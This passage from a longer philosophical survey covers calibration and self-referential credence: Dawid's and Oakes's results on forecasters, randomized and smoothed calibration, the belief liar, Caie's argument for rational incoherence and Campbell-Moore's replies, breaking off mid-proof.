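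## Dawid and Oakes: no forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

A diagonal argument also works against an agent who only forecasts tomorrow's weather and has no opinions about arithmetic or herself. The demand she cannot always meet is calibration, the fifth of the six. A. P. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that every coherent forecaster is certain she will be calibrated in the long run. But David Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather.

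### Calibration on a sequence and on selected days

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain each evening and learns the next day whether it rained. Let p be her forecast for a given day, and let y be 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it doesn't. She is calibrated on an infinite sequence of outcomes if it rains on 30% of the days for which she announced 30%, on 80% of the days for which she announced 80%, and so on.

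A forecaster may seldom give exactly the same forecast twice, so Dawid groups the days on which the forecast was close to a given value. More generally, he lets a critic choose any set of days and compares the share of rainy days in the set with the average forecast for the set. The critic decides each evening whether to include the next day, using only the record so far and the new forecast. If he could also use the next day's weather, he could choose only dry days, and even a good forecaster would fail.

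Whether a forecaster counts as calibrated depends on the choice of test sets. Foster and Hart (2023) describe a place where wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated if we sort the days by forecast. But if a critic checks only every other day, starting with the first, it rained on all of those days even though the second forecaster announced 50%. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that if two sequences of forecasts both meet his calibration criterion on the same outcomes, they must agree in the long run.

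In *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, Gordon Belot (2013) also defines a very weak standard, high-low calibration. It uses only two test sets, the days with a forecast of at least 0.5 and the days with a lower forecast. Just about any interesting notion of calibration implies high-low calibration, so a forecaster who fails it fails those too.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

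Dawid's theorem is about a forecaster who has coherent credences over whole sequences of weather and conditions on each day's outcome. A critic selects test days by any permitted method. The forecaster has credence 1 that, if the critic selects infinitely many days, the gap between the share of those days that are rainy and her average forecast for them tends to zero. The proof treats her forecasts as prices for bets on rain.

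1. On each selected day, let the critic buy a ticket from her that pays $1 if it rains, at the price p. He gains y − p. By her own credences this is a fair bet, with an expected gain of zero given everything she knows that evening.
2. Let him shrink his stakes, buying one ticket on the first selected day, half a ticket on the second, a third of a ticket on the third, and so on. The variance of the gain on one full ticket (its average squared distance from the expected value) is at most 1/4. So the variance of his total gain never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41.
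3. The total gain from a series of fair bets whose variance stays bounded settles on a finite value with probability 1. This is a case of the martingale convergence theorem.
4. If her forecasts were too low by 0.1 on average in the long run, his total would grow roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no upper limit. A standard lemma extends this to every case in which the average error doesn't tend to zero. So it does tend to zero, with probability 1. ∎

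"With probability 1" again means according to the agent's own credences, as in Gaifman and Snir's convergence results. Dawid found this troubling. Suppose that each evening the agent names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. Coherence commits her to treating the results as independent tosses of a fair coin. Even if the maximum has exceeded her figure on 800 of 1,000 days, she must still give a credence of 0.5 to it doing so tomorrow. A sensible person would correct for such a record, but it would be incoherent for her to do so, because her figures already take the record into account. Dawid concluded that people should hold their own credences as tentatively as they would a statistical model, and replace them if they perform badly, even though the replacements may not do better.

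In a published comment, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a very mild constraint. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but others have no reason to share that certainty. He also pointed out that the forecaster in the theorem has decided in advance how she would respond to every possible record, which no human could do. If she did so with any care, she would have allowed for a run of bad forecasts from the start and changed her forecasts long before the thousandth day.

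This makes her certainty less absurd, but it leaves open whether any prior is broad enough to correct itself on every sequence. Dawid doubted that such a prior exists but did not rule it out.

### The sequence that defeats a given forecaster

Oakes's one-page answer starts with any function f that turns a forecast x into a different number f(x), also between 0 and 1. For example, f might add ½ to every forecast up to ½ and turn each higher forecast x into 1 − x. Suppose it rains with probability f(x) whenever the forecaster announces x. She is then miscalibrated at every value she uses many times. With the example f, it rains on about 80% of the days for which she announced 30%, and on about 40% of the days for which she announced 60%.

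Dawid's comment on Oakes's note gave a deterministic version, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) call this the standard construction in *Defensive Forecasting*. Suppose the forecasts for four days are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. It then rains on both days with a forecast of 0.4 and on neither day with a forecast of 0.6, so the forecasts are miscalibrated even though their average, 0.5, matches the overall frequency of rain.

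The same happens to any deterministic rule. The record so far determines the next forecast, and the forecast determines the next outcome, so each rule generates one definite infinite sequence. On every day with a forecast below 0.5, the outcome is more than 0.5 above the forecast. On every other day, it is at least 0.5 below. At least one of these two kinds of day occurs infinitely often, and on those days the average error never shrinks below 0.5. So the forecaster is not even high-low calibrated on this sequence. ∎

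Learning from the record doesn't help. Consider a Bayesian who treats the weather as a coin of unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior. After r rainy days out of n, she gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). Her forecasts run 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and the weather alternates forever between dry and wet, starting with a dry day. If she had used a rule that could detect this simple pattern, the construction would have produced different weather.

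Hilary Putnam had used the same idea in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a logical rule that fixes how strongly any body of evidence supports a prediction. Putnam required that a program be able to compute the rule's credences. He also required that, if the data follow a pattern that a program can generate, the rule eventually give the correct next item a credence above one half and keep doing so. No rule meets both requirements. If a program can compute the rule, another program can run it and always output the item that the rule does not favour. This output is a computable pattern, but the rule never gives the correct next item a credence above one half. The argument is diagonal because it applies the rule to data made from the rule's own results, much as the diagonal lemma applies a formula to its own code. Unlike Putnam's conclusion, Oakes's also covers rules that no program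 can compute.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Dawid's theorem and Oakes's result are compatible, because each coherent forecaster gives credence 0 to the set of sequences on which she fails. Whether she is entitled to do so is disputed. Belot reports that Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which all computable forecasters fail. Schervish concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid replied that the sequences in this second group must still be sparse in some sense, since every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the whole group credence 0. His reply is not very reassuring, because it relies on the opinions of the same forecasters whose confidence is in question.

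Belot used topology instead of counting sequences. In topology, a "meagre" set is one small enough to neglect, and a game can define such sets. Two players take turns extending a record of the weather, each adding as many days as they like. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can always keep the resulting infinite sequence out of it. She can do this for the set of sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated. On each turn she makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, and continues until the average error on the low-forecast days is at least 0.25 or the average error on the high-forecast days is below −0.25. Whatever the first player does, at least one of these averages passes its threshold infinitely often, so it never settles at zero. The sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated therefore form a meagre set. Since there are only countably many programs,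 the sequences on which at least one computable forecaster is calibrated also form a meagre set.

Belot objects that Bayesianism, as an account of rationality, requires people to be certain that they will succeed at a task even when they know that success is rare among the possibilities. A companion paper, *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride, makes the same objection to theorems that a Bayesian's credences will converge to the truth.

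Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that the topological standard defeats itself, because it calls for extreme credences. On a topologically typical sequence, the share of rainy days swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. An agent whose credences followed topological typicality would therefore have to be certain in advance that the frequency of rain will never converge, and that certainty is itself immodest. They suggest judging modesty by whether people with rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, object that this reply attributes conditions to Belot that he doesn't endorse, and that a more compelling version of his argument is available. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts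 Belot's argument against agents with a single precise credence in each claim, but holds that it doesn't neatly extend to agents with imprecise credences.

The topological part of the argument seems weak, since we have no reason to expect real weather to be typical in this sense. But part of the complaint doesn't depend on topology. By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster must give credence 0 to the hypothesis that the weather will go against every forecast she makes, because she would then be miscalibrated. Since she updates by conditioning, no record of failure could persuade her of it. Whether this matters depends on whether anyone can read her forecasts and act against them.

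### Random forecasts

In the standard construction, an opponent chooses the weather after seeing each forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, remove this advantage by letting the forecaster draw each forecast at random. The opponent may know her method and all past forecasts and weather, and so the probability of each possible forecast tonight, but he must choose before seeing the result of the draw. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes this as the usual set-up. The forecaster can then bring her announced probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as she likes, whatever the opponent does.

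Slides by the game theorist Sergiu Hart (2015) outline a short proof that he found in 1995.

1. Allow only forecasts on a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and fix the number of days in advance. This makes a finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.
2. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, she could work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest point on the grid. Over a long enough game, she would be calibrated to within about the width of the grid.
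3. By the minimax theorem for finite games of this kind, if she has a good reply to each random strategy of the opponent, she also has a single random strategy that is good against all of them. So she can be nearly calibrated without knowing his strategy. ∎

The amount of randomness can be small. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an algorithm that randomises only between two very close forecasts. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to decide whether to announce a 0.49 or 0.51 chance of rain. Her opponent would like rain after 0.49 and a dry day after 0.51, but he has to choose the weather before the toss. If he makes it rain on half the days, it rains on about half the days with each forecast. If he makes it rain more often, she can raise both forecasts.

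This result weakens the original demand in three ways: the forecaster only has to be calibrated to within a margin, she only has to succeed with high probability over her own random draws, and the opponent must not see the draw. Belot notes that if the opponent sees the number she announces, randomising makes no difference, because the standard construction uses only that number. The margin also matters because, according to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), failures like Oakes's return for random forecasts if the forecaster always uses the same fixed grid.

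A number that someone picks by tossing a coin is not generally her degree of belief, so the theorem guarantees calibrated announcements but not calibrated credences. The theorem also makes calibration weaker evidence of expertise, as Foster and Hart point out, because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather.

Unlike limit-computable credences, these guarantees specify how fast the error shrinks. Gupta and Ramdas prove that for a fixed margin, the error after T days can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, and that no faster rate is possible in general. They also show that a forecaster who may announce a narrow interval instead of a number can improve faster, without randomising.

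Without a fixed margin, researchers usually study the total error, which is found by taking the difference between the actual and expected number of rainy days for each forecast value and adding up the sizes of these differences. For a long time, the best known guarantee was that the total error over T days grows no faster than T^(2/3). The average error per day then shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), which, ignoring constant factors, is 0.1 after a thousand days and 0.01 after a million. Yuval Dagan and colleagues proved a better guarantee in 2025. In 2026, Zihan Zhang gave an efficient method that also improves on T^(2/3), and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) is about giving explicit figures for the improvement.

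### Smoothed tests

A forecaster whose forecasts are public may still pass calibration tests if they weight days gradually. Kakade and Foster (2004), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, use a deterministic algorithm that makes public predictions and is "weakly calibrated". An ordinary test counts a day fully if its forecast lies in a given band and ignores it otherwise, so a tiny change in a forecast near the edge of the band can change whether the day counts. Weak calibration uses weights that vary continuously with the forecast. In the test for 0.5, for example, a forecast of 0.5 might count fully, one of 0.49 nine-tenths as much, and one of 0.4 not at all.

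Vovk and colleagues give a short proof that deterministic forecasts can pass such tests. Each evening a critic states the number of tickets on rain, S(p), that he will buy at each possible price p. S(p) may be negative, meaning he sells tickets, but it must change continuously with p. If the forecaster announces p and the outcome is y, the critic gains S(p) × (y − p). The forecaster chooses p as follows.

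- If S(p) is zero for some p, she announces that p, and he gains nothing.
- If S(p) is always positive, she announces 1. He then pays the full dollar for each ticket and cannot gain.
- If S(p) is always negative, she announces 0. He then gives his tickets away and again cannot gain.

One of the three cases must apply, because a continuous function cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. The critic therefore never makes money, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the weather. One can combine a collection of smoothed calibration tests into a single strategy S that would make the critic rich if the forecaster failed any of them. Since the critic doesn't grow rich, the forecaster passes them all.

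Against the standard construction, her forecasts approach 0.5. It still rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so a test that separates forecasts below 0.5 from the rest would show that she is miscalibrated. But anyone who measures her forecasts with limited precision sees only that she announces about 0.5 and that it rains about half the time. The forecaster with the uniform prior shows a similar pattern. It never rains on days when that forecast is 0.5 or higher, but the forecasts eventually all fall between 0.49 and 0.51, and it rains on half of those days.

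This repair requires neither luck nor secrecy, and weakens only the sharpness of the tests. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) states that a forecaster whose forecasts leak in advance can still guarantee smooth calibration, but not ordinary calibration. The computation is also easy when there are two possible outcomes. In their experiments, Vovk and colleagues find a zero of S by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. With many possible outcomes the search is much harder, and *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* argues that no efficient general method is likely to exist.

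The forecaster also has to ignore some information. If she knew the opponent's rule and her own exact forecast, she could deduce tomorrow's weather. She would then want to change the forecast, but changing it would also change the weather.

### Calibration and deference

Calibration matters mostly to people who rely on a forecast. Philosophers express this reliance with a reflection principle: if you trust a forecaster, then your credence in A, supposing that her credence in A is r, should be r. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, use this principle to justify one of the main accounts of calibration. They define a predictor as calibrated if the average outcome is r among the cases for which it predicts r. This has the same form as the reflection principle, with frequencies in place of your credences.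 So if you know that a forecaster is calibrated, and nothing else that bears on tomorrow, you should adopt her forecast. If you know more, adopting it may be a mistake. For example, in the place where wet and dry days alternate, someone who knows today's weather should not adopt a forecast of 50% for tomorrow.

Derr and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, calibration is equivalent to having no swap regret. A forecaster has swap regret if she would have done better by replacing every forecast of one value with some other value. In the four-day example, replacing 0.4 with 1 and 0.6 with 0 would have reduced the average squared error from 0.36 to zero. But this comparison holds the weather fixed, and if she had announced 1 on the first two days, the opponent's rule would have kept them dry. Her record does have the flaw that swap regret measures, but making these swaps would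 not help her against this opponent.

The definitions in this work assume a fixed distribution of cases, and one of the paper's examples suggests how that assumption can fail. Schools in Wisconsin use a system that predicts which pupils will graduate on time, and the authorities use its risk categories to decide whom to help. If the help works, some pupils graduate on time because the system predicted they would not.

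### When the world can read the forecast

Oakes's result applies to a dualistic forecaster too, because the sequence that defeats her rule exists whether or not anyone consults her. But she has good reason not to worry, since weather that isn't affected by her forecasts could go against them every day only by an extraordinary coincidence. If she faces an opponent, she can randomize her forecasts by tossing a coin where he can't see it.

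An embedded agent cannot always assume this, because other people may be able to observe or predict its forecasts. Suppose Alice, whose boss promotes only people who lack confidence, comes up for a bonus every year on the same terms. Choosing her credence with a private coin doesn't help her if her boss responds to the credence she ends up with. And if she is coherent and conditions on each year's decision, she must give credence 0 to the whole sequence of decisions her boss will in fact make.

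A forecaster can be calibrated even when forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear that a traffic jam is likely, so that a forecast of x makes the chance of a jam 0.9 − 0.8x. A forecast of 0.5 then makes the chance exactly 0.5, and a forecaster who announces it every day is calibrated. A forecast that equals the chance it produces is called a fixed point. One exists whenever the chance f(x) depends continuously on the forecast x, because f(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0 and at most zero when x = 1, so it equals zero for some x from 0 to 1. Oakes's function can lack a fixed point only because it jumps at ½. Alice's chance of a bonus also jumps, from 1 to 0, when her credence reaches one half.

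The two repairs deal with such jumps by randomising across them or by using tests too coarse to detect them. Reflective oracles, a later construction, also randomise at the jump.

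## Exact knowledge of one's own credences: the belief liar and Caie's challenge

A forecaster can protect herself from a hostile boss or bookmaker by hiding her forecasts, but this doesn't help with the belief liar, because her own credence determines whether it is true. The belief liar for r = 0.5 is the sentence β that is provably equivalent to Pr(β) < 0.5. Because of β, a forecaster with exact introspection can't have coherent credences.

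### The impossibility proof

Suppose Alice is coherent, certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and has exact introspection, so that whenever P(φ) = r she is certain that Pr(φ) = r. Her credence in β is below 0.5, equal to 0.5 or above it.

1. Suppose it is below 0.5, say 0.3. By exact introspection, Alice is certain that Pr(β) = 0.3, and therefore that Pr(β) < 0.5. Arithmetic proves that this is equivalent to β, so coherence requires P(β) = 1.
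2. Suppose it is exactly 0.5. Alice is then certain that Pr(β) = 0.5, so she gives credence 0 to the claim that Pr(β) < 0.5. Coherence requires P(β) = 0.
3. Suppose it is above 0.5, say 0.8. Alice is certain that Pr(β) = 0.8, so she again gives credence 0 to the claim that Pr(β) < 0.5, and coherence again requires P(β) = 0.

Each case contradicts its own assumption, so no coherent P has exact introspection. ∎

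An agent who knows her exact credence in the belief liar must change it to 1 if it is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The same rule determines the weather in the standard construction for defeating a forecaster. The rule has no fixed point because it jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5.

The proof assumes very little about the coherence of Alice's credences. In Campbell-Moore's version, she only has to know whether her credence reaches the threshold, give equal credence to provably equivalent sentences, and give credence 0 to the negation of anything she is certain of. In *Paradox and Belief*, Michael Caie (2011) gives a version with a threshold of 0.9. He points out that the conflict remains even if the credences in a sentence and its negation can add up to less than 1, as in Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival to the Bayesian account.

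Some sentences about one's own credence don't cause this trouble. Campbell-Moore adapts an example of Jennifer Carr's in which a reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at least 0.5. Whether you are certain that you will manage it or certain that you won't, you are right. Exact introspection fails only for sentences that undermine whatever credence one has in them.

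In the case of her promotion, unlike with β, Alice could still doubt what she has heard about her boss. Andy Egan and Adam Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, argue that someone in her position should doubt it, because a rational agent should never believe that her own opinions on some matter tend to be false.

A coherent Alice must give a credence of at least 0.5 to a falsehood about her own credence. Let x be her credence in β, which is also her credence in the claim that Pr(β) < 0.5. If x is below 0.5, this claim is true, and she gives its negation a credence of 1 − x, which is more than 0.5. If x is 0.5 or more, the claim is false, and she gives it a credence of x. Her credence in the falsehood is exactly 0.5 only if x is 0.5. In that case she can still be certain that her credence in β lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and be unsure only whether it is just below 0.5. Christiano and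 colleagues later built on this possibility, with a coherent P that assigns probability 1 to true statements locating its own values within any margin.

### The Knower paradox and its successors

Similar results for all-or-nothing attitudes are much older. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the Knower paradox in 1960. Caie presents it using an agent called Alpha and a sentence κ, which states that Alpha does not know that κ is true. The paradox assumes that what someone knows is true, and that someone who knowingly deduces a conclusion by a method she knows to be valid knows the conclusion.

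1. Suppose Alpha knows that κ is true. Then κ is true, so Alpha does not know that it is. This is a contradiction, so Alpha does not know that κ is true.
2. But that is what κ states, so κ is true.
3. Alpha can follow this proof as well as we can. If she does, she knows that κ is true, which contradicts step 1. ∎

Montague generalised the result in *Syntactical Treatments of Modality* (1963). Suppose we express "it is necessary that" by a predicate that applies to the codes of sentences. If every necessary sentence is true and every theorem is necessary, then a contradiction follows with a small amount of arithmetic.

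Richmond Thomason's *A Note on Syntactical Treatments of Modality* (1980) showed that diagonal arguments threaten belief even though beliefs can be false. Suppose an agent believes the theorems of arithmetic and the logical consequences of her beliefs, and that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. Suppose also that she trusts herself, in the sense that for each sentence she believes "if I believe this, it is true". Take a sentence δ that is provably equivalent to "I do not believe δ".

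1. By the equivalence, she believes that if δ is false, then she believes δ. By self-trust, she believes that if she believes δ, then δ is true. Together these imply δ, so she believes δ.
2. She therefore believes that she believes δ. By the equivalence, this implies that δ is false, so she believes that too. Since everything follows from a contradiction, she believes every sentence. ∎

Graded belief lets Alice have a credence of 0.5 in β instead of accepting or rejecting it, but the impossibility proof shows that the extra values don't help as long as her self-knowledge is exact. The proof assumes that she can tell both when her credence reaches the threshold and when it falls short, and does not require self-trust.

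### Why exact self-knowledge seemed reasonable

Some people regard credences about one's own present credences as trivial. On this view, Alice can be unsure whether it will rain, but not about how confident she is that it will. Exact introspection is this view stated as a principle.

A sure-loss argument also seems to support it. Suppose Alice's credence in rain is 0.6, but she is only 0.7 confident that her credence is 0.6. A bookmaker who knows her prices gives her 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if her credence in rain is 0.6. Since her credence is 0.6, she has to pay out $1 and loses 30 cents whether or not it rains.

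In the ordinary sure-loss argument, the bets lose in every logically possible case. Here the bet loses only in the cases where Alice has the credences she actually has. If we count only those cases, a bookmaker can also guarantee a loss on β, whatever her credence in it. At a credence of 0.3, β is true, so he buys a ticket on β from her for 30 cents and collects a dollar. At 0.8, β is false, so he sells her a worthless ticket for 80 cents. At 0.5 she loses 50 cents, the least she can lose on a one-dollar ticket. Campbell-Moore proves that every sentence that undermines all credences in this way exposes an agent to such a loss. Nobody can therefore meet the standard that requires exact introspection, which seems a good reason not to rely on that standard.

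Caie's paradox doesn't depend on this argument, because it assumes only that knowing one's own credences is not irrational. He combines this with the principle that someone who has done nothing irrational so far can always go on to meet the demands of rationality. Suppose Alice happens to have perfect access to her credence in β. She has made no mistake, but she cannot be coherent. So besides denying that rationality requires perfect self-knowledge, a defender of coherence has to say that this knowledge is impossible or somehow defective, or that a blameless agent can end up with no rational option.

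An ideal agent may not have to be certain about herself in every respect. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, asks what an ideal agent should believe about her own cognitive perfection, and raises the worry that even a perfect agent might be unsure of it. But an agent can doubt that her credences are good and still know what they are.

### Caie's case for incoherence

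In his dissertation, Caie explored keeping the principles of rationality and weakening classical logic for claims about belief. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), he argued that rationality may instead require incoherent credences. One of his reasons is the conflict with introspection. Another starts from the accuracy argument for coherence, which James Joyce introduced in 1998.

The accuracy argument relies on a measure of how far an agent's credences are from the truth. Under squared error, a common measure, a credence of x in a sentence has an error of (1 − x)² if the sentence is true and x² if it is false. For every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower total error in every possible situation, so an incoherent agent could have been closer to the truth with coherent credences.

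Let x be Alice's credence in β and y her credence in "not β". The pair x = 0.5, y = 1 is incoherent, and the coherent pair x = 0.25, y = 0.75 has a lower error whether β is true or false. But if Alice lowers her credence in β from 0.5 to 0.25, β changes from false to true.

| Pair (x, y) | Error if β is true | Error if β is false | Error once Alice has these credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
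| (0.25, 0.75) | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If Alice moved to the supposedly better pair, her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie concludes that we should compare only the errors in the last column, because the others belong to situations that cannot occur while Alice has those credences. Like Wald's theorem, the accuracy argument assumes that the facts don't depend on the agent's choice, but the truth of β does.

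We can find the best pair by this standard directly.

1. If x is at least 0.5, β is false and the total error is x² + (1 − y)². This is smallest at x = 0.5 and y = 1, where it is 0.25.
2. If x is below 0.5, β is true and the total error is (1 − x)² + y². The first term alone is more than 0.25.
3. So the best pair is x = 0.5, y = 1. If we allow only coherent pairs, y must equal 1 − x, and the error is 2x² in the first case and 2(1 − x)² in the second. The best coherent pair is x = 0.5, y = 0.5, with an error of 0.5.

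Alice therefore doubles her error by being coherent. Caie's pair also does better than the best coherent pair when they are ranked by betting losses. Suppose a bookmaker trades one-dollar tickets on β and on "not β" at Alice's prices, and chooses whether to buy or sell each ticket. At the best coherent pair, he sells her the first ticket and buys the second, and she loses a dollar. At Caie's pair, she loses 50 cents on the first ticket and nothing on the second. Caie suggests that an agent who cannot avoid a guaranteed loss should make it as small as possible.

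### What else Caie's standard requires

Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and developed the reply in her thesis. She shows that if we choose credences by how much error they would have once adopted, we lose more than coherence.

- It can require different credences in sentences that are plainly equivalent. The best credences in β and in "β and β" are 0.5 and 0. At 0.5, β is false, so the second credence has no error.
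- It can require negative credences. Take a sentence that is true exactly if one's credence in it is above −0.25 and below 0.5. The best number is −0.25, which makes the sentence false with an error of only 0.0625. One can rule out negative credences from the start, but then accuracy no longer explains why credences lie between 0 and 1.
- It can conflict with introspection. Replace "below 0.5" in the belief liar with "at most 0.5". The best credence is still 0.5, but the sentence is now true. An agent who gives it a credence of 0.5, and gives the same credence to the claim it is equivalent to, is only half confident of a truth about her own credence.
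- It depends on how we measure error. Take a sentence δ that is true exactly if one's credence in δ is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while one's credence in "not δ" is at least 0.2. With squared error, the best credences in δ and "not δ" are 0.6 and 0.2, with a total error of 0.20. If we add up the plain distances from the truth instead, the best credences are 0.5 and 0, with a total of 0.5.

Caie could accept the first two results as strange but harmless. The third is more damaging, because the conflict between coherence and introspection was one of his reasons for giving up coherence, and an agent who follows his standard may end up with neither. The fourth means that his argument lacks an advantage of the original accuracy argument, which leads to coherence on a wide range of measures. It also creates a conflict between Caie's two lines of argument. Campbell-Moore proves that minimising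 the average guaranteed loss on one-dollar tickets is the same as minimising the average plain distance. For δ, an agent who minimises squared error therefore doesn't minimise that loss.

### Judging credences from the current ones

These results suggest that Caie's standard is wrong, but they don't explain why. Campbell-Moore's explanation uses a distinction she finds in work by Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein and by Carr. Caie asks how much error Alice would have if she came to hold certain credences. We can also ask how accurate those credences look from the perspective of her current ones. In that case, Alice considers alternative credences while holding the facts about β as her current credences determine them.

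Suppose Alice's current credences in β and "not β" are 1/3 and 2/3. Under Caie's standard, she should move to 0.5 and 1. She could answer the second question by using her current credences to weight the possible errors of each alternative. With squared error, she would keep her current credences, as any coherent agent would. But this method doesn't take into account what β is about. Campbell-Moore describes Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and certain that her credence in heads is 1. Her credences are coherent, so by this method she has no reason to change them, although she is completely wrong about herself.

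Campbell-Moore therefore proposes that an agent who knows her own credences should work out from them whether β is true, and use that truth value to judge the accuracy of every alternative. Alice's credence in β is 1/3, so β is true and the most accurate credences are 1 in β and 0 in its negation. These are coherent, and the argument for incoherence no longer works. But if Alice adopts them, β becomes false, and the most accurate credences are now 0 and 1. If she moves again, β becomes true again. Whatever credences Alice has, others are more accurate by this measure, and this includes Caie's. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, Alice is certain that β is false, but if she lowered her credence in β to 0, she would make it true.

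The reply therefore blocks Caie's conclusion but doesn't specify which credence Alice should have. We can recover stable answers only by giving up precise credences or classical logic, as Campbell-Moore does in her formal semantics, which uses ranges or sets of numbers.

The wider dispute is about whether beliefs may be assessed by their effects on what is true. Greaves considered a version of Alice's promotion in which the chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is Alice's credence that she will get it. If we count the effect of her credence on the chance, her expected squared error is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is smallest at x = 0.5. If we don't, Alice should match her credence to the chance, which also gives 0.5, because x equals 1 − x only at that value. The two standards give the same answer here because the chance changes gradually with her credence, but they give different answers for β.

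They also disagree if someone offers to reward a false belief. Suppose a mind reader will make ten coins all land heads if Alice gives credence 0 to the existence of a desk she can plainly see, and will otherwise toss them fairly. If she adopts the false belief, she has an error of 1 about the desk and none about the coins. If she doesn't, she has no error about the desk, but her credence of 0.5 in heads for each coin adds up to an error of 2.5. If the effects of her beliefs count, she should stop believing in the desk. Most people would say the false belief may be useful to her but is not rational in the sense that matters for evidence. Konek and Levinstein similarly hold that credences are valuable because they fit the world, and that making the world fit them is a different achievement.

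This seems right about the desk, since there is a fact about it for Alice's credence to fit. It is less clearly right about β, whose truth value depends on her credence. Her credence in β could fit only a truth value that her present credence has produced. Konek and Levinstein's view therefore gives a good reason to reject Caie's standard in general, but it offers Alice little guidance about β.

### Betting at other prices

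Campbell-Moore suggests that an agent should not use her credences as betting prices in such cases. If Alice has credence 0 in β and knows it, she can see that β is true, so she should pay anything up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if β is true. If her credence is 0.5, she should pay nothing for it. At these prices, no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money. Prices can also differ from credences for more familiar reasons, for example if the bookmaker knows more than the agent, or if the offer of a bet is evidence about the outcome.

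This proposal is not available to someone who defines credences as betting prices. It also assumes that Alice knows her credence in β. A coherent Alice with a credence of 0.5 in β gives the same credence to the claim that Pr(β) < 0.5. She is therefore unsure whether β is true and has no reason to consider the ticket worthless. At Caie's pair, however, she is certain that β is false and can refuse to buy. So the advice works better for his incoherent agent than for the coherent agent it was meant to protect. Campbell-Moore also leaves open how to price mixed sentences such as "the coin lands heads or β".

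### Suspending judgment

Alice could also suspend judgment and have no credence in β, which gives up the first of the six demands. The proof then doesn't go through, because it starts from the value of her credence. But suppose Pr(β) < 0.5 means that she has a credence in β and that it is below 0.5. Then β is false if she has no credence in it. If she knows that she has none, she can work out that β is false, so she has conclusive evidence about a question on which she is meant to have no opinion.

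In the all-or-nothing case, Caie discusses a reply of this kind, which he attributes to Earl Conee (1987). If someone would lose her evidence by responding to it in the usual way, perhaps that evidence does not require her to respond. Applied to β, this would allow Alice to leave the matter open although she could settle it, because settling it would destroy her grounds.

Caie objects that a variant of the paradox makes no use of evidence. Let ρ be the proposition that Alpha does not believe ρ. If Alpha does not believe ρ and is aware of this, she believes that she does not believe ρ. But this is ρ itself, so she believes ρ after all. An agent with perfect access to her beliefs therefore cannot suspend judgment about ρ. If she does believe ρ, she believes both that she believes it and that she doesn't. In response to doubts that ρ exists, Caie argues that we can easily construct sentences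 that refer to the propositions they express, and that people can have beliefs with these sentences as their content.

Suspension has to spread in a similar way for credences. If Alice treats provably equivalent sentences alike, she cannot suspend judgment about β without also suspending it about whether Pr(β) < 0.5. So she avoids the contradiction by being unable to say whether she has a low credence in β. This may be reasonable, but she gives up some self-knowledge, as a coherent agent with a credence of 0.5 does.

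### Deferring to a rational credence

The difficulty that arises from self-knowledge also arises when Alice relies on someone else's credences. Suppose she defers to Bea in a weak sense. Alice's credence in a sentence is at least 0.5 on the supposition that Bea's is at least 0.5, and below 0.5 on the supposition that Bea's is below 0.5. Campbell-Moore proves that no coherent agent can do this for every sentence. Let γ be a sentence provably equivalent to "Bea's credence in γ is below 0.5".

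1. Suppose Alice gives γ a positive credence. On the supposition that γ is true, her credence in γ is 1. But to suppose that γ is true is to suppose that Bea's credence in it is below 0.5, so deference requires a credence below 0.5.
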